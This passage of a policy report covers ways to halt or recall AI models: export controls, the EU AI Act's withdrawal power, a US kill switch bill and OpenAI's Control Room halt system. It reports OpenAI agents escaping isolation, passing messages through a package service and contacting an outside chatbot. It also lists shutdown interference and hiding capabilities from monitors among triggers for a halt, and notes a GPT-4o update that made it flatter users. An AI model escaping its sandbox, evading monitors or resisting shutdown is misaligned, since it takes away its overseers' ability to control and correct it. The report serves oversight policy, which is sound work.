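Export controls would also be a poor way to stop a misbehaving model, because they restrict who may receive a technology. The June order cut off all users only because Anthropic could not identify the foreign ones, a limitation the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka attributed to a design that protects users' privacy. A developer that recorded nationality could fully comply with a similar order and still serve Americans, whom a deceptive or destructive model would harm as much as anyone.

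The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Officials can track equipment by serial number, but they have no such inventory for software. The controls would probably have little effect on a model that a foreign developer trains and runs abroad.

### The European Commission's power

Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. In the Act's definitions, which were written for AI systems, a withdrawal stops further supply and a recall also disables what customers already have. For a hosted model the two are nearly the same, because the developer can refuse every request. If customers have downloaded the model's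 weights, the developer can easily withdraw the model, but recalling it is close to impossible.

Although the Commission only "requests" these measures, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about eleven days of revenue. The Commission can request lesser measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Under the article, it can request withdrawal without such a finding, provided withdrawal is necessary and appropriate.

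The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. In an FAQ on the AI Act Service Desk, it calls technical talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where talks are not enough. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, lists withdrawal last among the office's measures, for serious cases. As of early December, there was no public sign that the Commission had asked anyone to withdraw a model.

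Before requesting a measure, the office may also open a formal dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The June recall ended similarly, with Anthropic getting its models back after making promises to the Commerce Department. The dialogue is optional, so the Commission could skip it in an emergency.

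The power covers only the EU market, so a developer could comply in full and keep selling the model in the United States. The article is also addressed to the model's provider, which here means the developer. If AWS were running the model in Stockholm, the Commission would be relying on the developer to get AWS to stop.

### A bill written for halts

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model answering, cut off particular users and shut the system down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, though the draft is dated July 13.

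The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance by audit or inspection. Preserving the weights would let investigators study the model, but somebody would have to guard them.

The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before. The definition does not mention who developed the system, so the bill could apply to Amazon or Microsoft as well as OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither the June order nor the EU's Article 93 applies directly to every company that runs a model.

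An order would have to wait for a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage, interference with a shutdown, a system hiding a capability from its monitors, and a system pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 probably would not count, because the model did what its users asked and nobody had reported serious harm. Officials would still need another law to order a halt because they feared what attackers might do next.

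The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems a company offers to others. The agents escaped from a test, and the model was unreleased.

In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu, who becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In the Senate, John Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill switch bill in September, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that no vote was in sight.

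### When the model itself misbehaves

In June officials feared that attackers would misuse a model that was otherwise working normally. A model that deceived its users or pursued its own aims would be harder to withdraw, partly because its developer might not recognise the problem. In 2026 OpenAI let some staff use a model it had trained for long tasks and saw failures that its tests had missed, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It paused access, added new tests and a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, then restored limited access. The pause was presumably easy because so few people were using the model.

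By the time anyone found such a fault in an old model, customers would have the model in many products from other suppliers, often without knowing it, as the Department of Veterans Affairs had Claude inside a security product. The technology research firm Forrester warned in *Total Recall* that the next suspension might come later in a model's life than Fable 5's did. Greenberg Traurig advised its clients to find out whether a supplier might keep sending requests to a suspended model.

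Hospitals or power companies might depend on the model too. The kill switch bill would make the department consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and it suggests moving operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version is a good substitute if the latest update introduced the fault, as when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

If the fault came from training data or methods that a family of models shared, earlier versions would be suspect too, and the developer might have to halt several models at once. Customers would then need a model from another company, and few of the projects in Kim's study were ready to make that switch. The other companies might also lack the computing power to serve them. In September 2026 Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users to protect capacity, even without an influx of customers from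 a rival's halted model.

Agents present a different difficulty, because a halt does not undo what they have already done. An agent might have paid a supplier without recording the payment, or changed the settings on half of a company's servers. Any ordinary program it started also keeps running, because the program does not need the model.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the escaped OpenAI agents used an internal service for storing software packages as a message board in July 2026, leaving files there although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. They also reached the internet through the service, which became unstable and went down on July 4. OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. Stopping the model would not have deleted the files, and a replacement agent that picked up the work could have read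 them. OpenAI later set its strongest models to attack its defences, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists communication across isolated tasks among the things those models managed to do.

An emergency halt would also have to cover the dedicated capacity, private arrangements and fine-tuned copies that normally continue after a retirement. On a partner's platform, the partner may be the only one who knows which customers have them.

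Nobody can halt copies of a model's weights that are outside the developer's control. Kilo, which sells a coding assistant, writes that no model with public weights has ever gone through a recall like Fable 5's, because copies sit on private hard drives and file-sharing networks. Kilo has a commercial reason to praise open models, but its point is sound. A website could stop offering the file, which would prevent some new users from getting it but wouldn't affect anyone who already had it. OpenAI has also published models with public weights. The kill switch bill directs officials updating the rules to consider how a company releases its weights, but gives them no way to retrieve copies.

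Some partners that offer these models are in other countries and subject to their laws. T-Systems sells Claude in Germany, and Core42 plans to offer a version of GPT-4o from Abu Dhabi until April 2027. If such a company passes requests on to the developer or an American cloud provider, either of those firms can cut off its access without its help. If it runs a copy of the model on its own machines, an American order might not bind it, and its government might disagree with the US government about the danger. The developer would then have to rely on its contract with the company.

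### Recall plans, fallback models and drills

O'Brien and colleagues published an early plan for this kind of withdrawal in 2023, when few companies had built much on these models. They recommended that developers keep control of access to their models, set up teams to prepare for incidents, and get customers to accept in advance that a model might be restricted or withdrawn. They also wanted developers, regulators and standards bodies to agree on a common approach. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on their plan, adds that a developer needs to decide in advance which thresholds will trigger action, and to log and monitor the model continuously.

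The kill switch bill uses their vocabulary. It would direct the department to consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", with steps from slowing a model down to switching it off. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days.

After the June recall, most of the new advice was for customers. Forrester recommends testing fallback models before they are needed and listing every process that depends on a specific model name. It also tells companies to ask their suppliers which AI models are in their products and how the suppliers will announce changes. Forrester advises against simply buying a non-American model, because that would replace one government's control with another's. Greenberg Traurig adds that companies should record when they lost access and what they used instead.

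This advice would not help a developer or its partners withdraw a model faster. It could still help indirectly, because a company that knows its customers have a working substitute has less reason to hesitate before withdrawing one. Forrester admits that the preparation takes real work, since models behave differently and software has to change to suit them.

An emergency halt would also need drills. The kill switch bill would require companies to maintain the ability to shut a model down, but not to practise doing it. There is no public record of any AI developer or cloud company rehearsing the withdrawal of a model from all its public platforms. The June recall came closest to a test, but it involved a new model that ran in only two Bedrock regions.

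Routine retirements would let developers practise an emergency halt with little extra disruption. The model is already being withdrawn and customers have had notice, so a developer and its partners could agree on a shutdown time, send the instruction without warning their own engineers, and time how long each platform takes. Customers on Bedrock would lose some months of service unless the developer waited for the partner's later date. The drill would measure how long the technical work and phone calls take, but not how long the decision takes, because it would already have been made.

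### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI has published the most detail about a working halt system. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with different safeguards for each. The halt system belongs to the research stage. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs, such as training and testing runs, and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

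When a monitor or a person decides to stop a job, Control Room receives the job's identifier. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. This works even if researchers have not built a stop function into their own programs. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the delay of up to 35 seconds to the software storing the results of recent permission checks for a short time. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay.

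If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. When this happens in research, OpenAI loses some work. In a public service with the same design, a fault in the halt system would cut off every customer, so a company might well choose to let requests through instead.

Control Room covers research jobs, not ChatGPT or the API. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services already run on a more centralised system with its own takedown and emergency procedures. OpenAI has not published how long those procedures take. The procedures alone would not stop the copies of its models that Microsoft and Amazon run.

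On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in its isolation and sent a question to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitors caught this within 15 minutes and that a person began looking into it three minutes later. Another two and a half hours passed before OpenAI stopped the job. It is unclear how much of that time went to deciding and how much to technical work, but a 35-second switch can shorten only the technical work.

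### Reasons to delay or reverse

Halting a popular model immediately costs its developer money, and the penalties for refusing may not outweigh the loss. Under the kill switch bill, a company that defied an emergency order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, that is about fifteen times a day's revenue from the system. But a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from one system would take in more each day than the maximum fine. The department could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue, and a court order would be harder to ignore.

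O'Brien and colleagues list harm to the company and coordination problems among the reasons a developer might not act. A developer that halts alone can lose its customers to a competitor whose model is just as dangerous. Anthropic's tests in June showed that several other models could do the work described in Amazon's report, which weakens the case for a halt. Kilo also cites a criticism, reported by CNBC, that the suspension gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. An order that covered every comparable model would treat competitors alike but leave customers with fewer substitutes.

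The evidence for a halt will often be open to dispute. In security researcher Katie Moussouris's account of the June bypass, relayed by Forrester, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but then helped, over several manual steps, when asked to fix it. Officials considered this a broken safeguard, while Moussouris considered it ordinary defensive work. Evidence that a model is misbehaving could be harder to interpret, because the same odd action might be a harmless mistake or a sign of something worse.

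Under the kill switch bill, a company would have to halt its model before it could dispute the order. It would then have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. If the department did not answer, the request would count as refused. A mistaken order could therefore stand for a week before the department had to respond. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill does not say what a company would have to show to have a halt lifted, so a halt could end in negotiation, as the June one did.

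Users press developers to bring back withdrawn models, as they did when OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days. A developer that had published its evidence for a halt would find it easier to resist that pressure, though publishing details of a serious flaw could help attackers while copies of the model were still running.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and after the September incident it stopped training and testing its most capable ones until October 1. Those pauses delayed its research but cut off no customers. There is no public example of a developer withdrawing a leading model on its own safety judgement after months of paid use.
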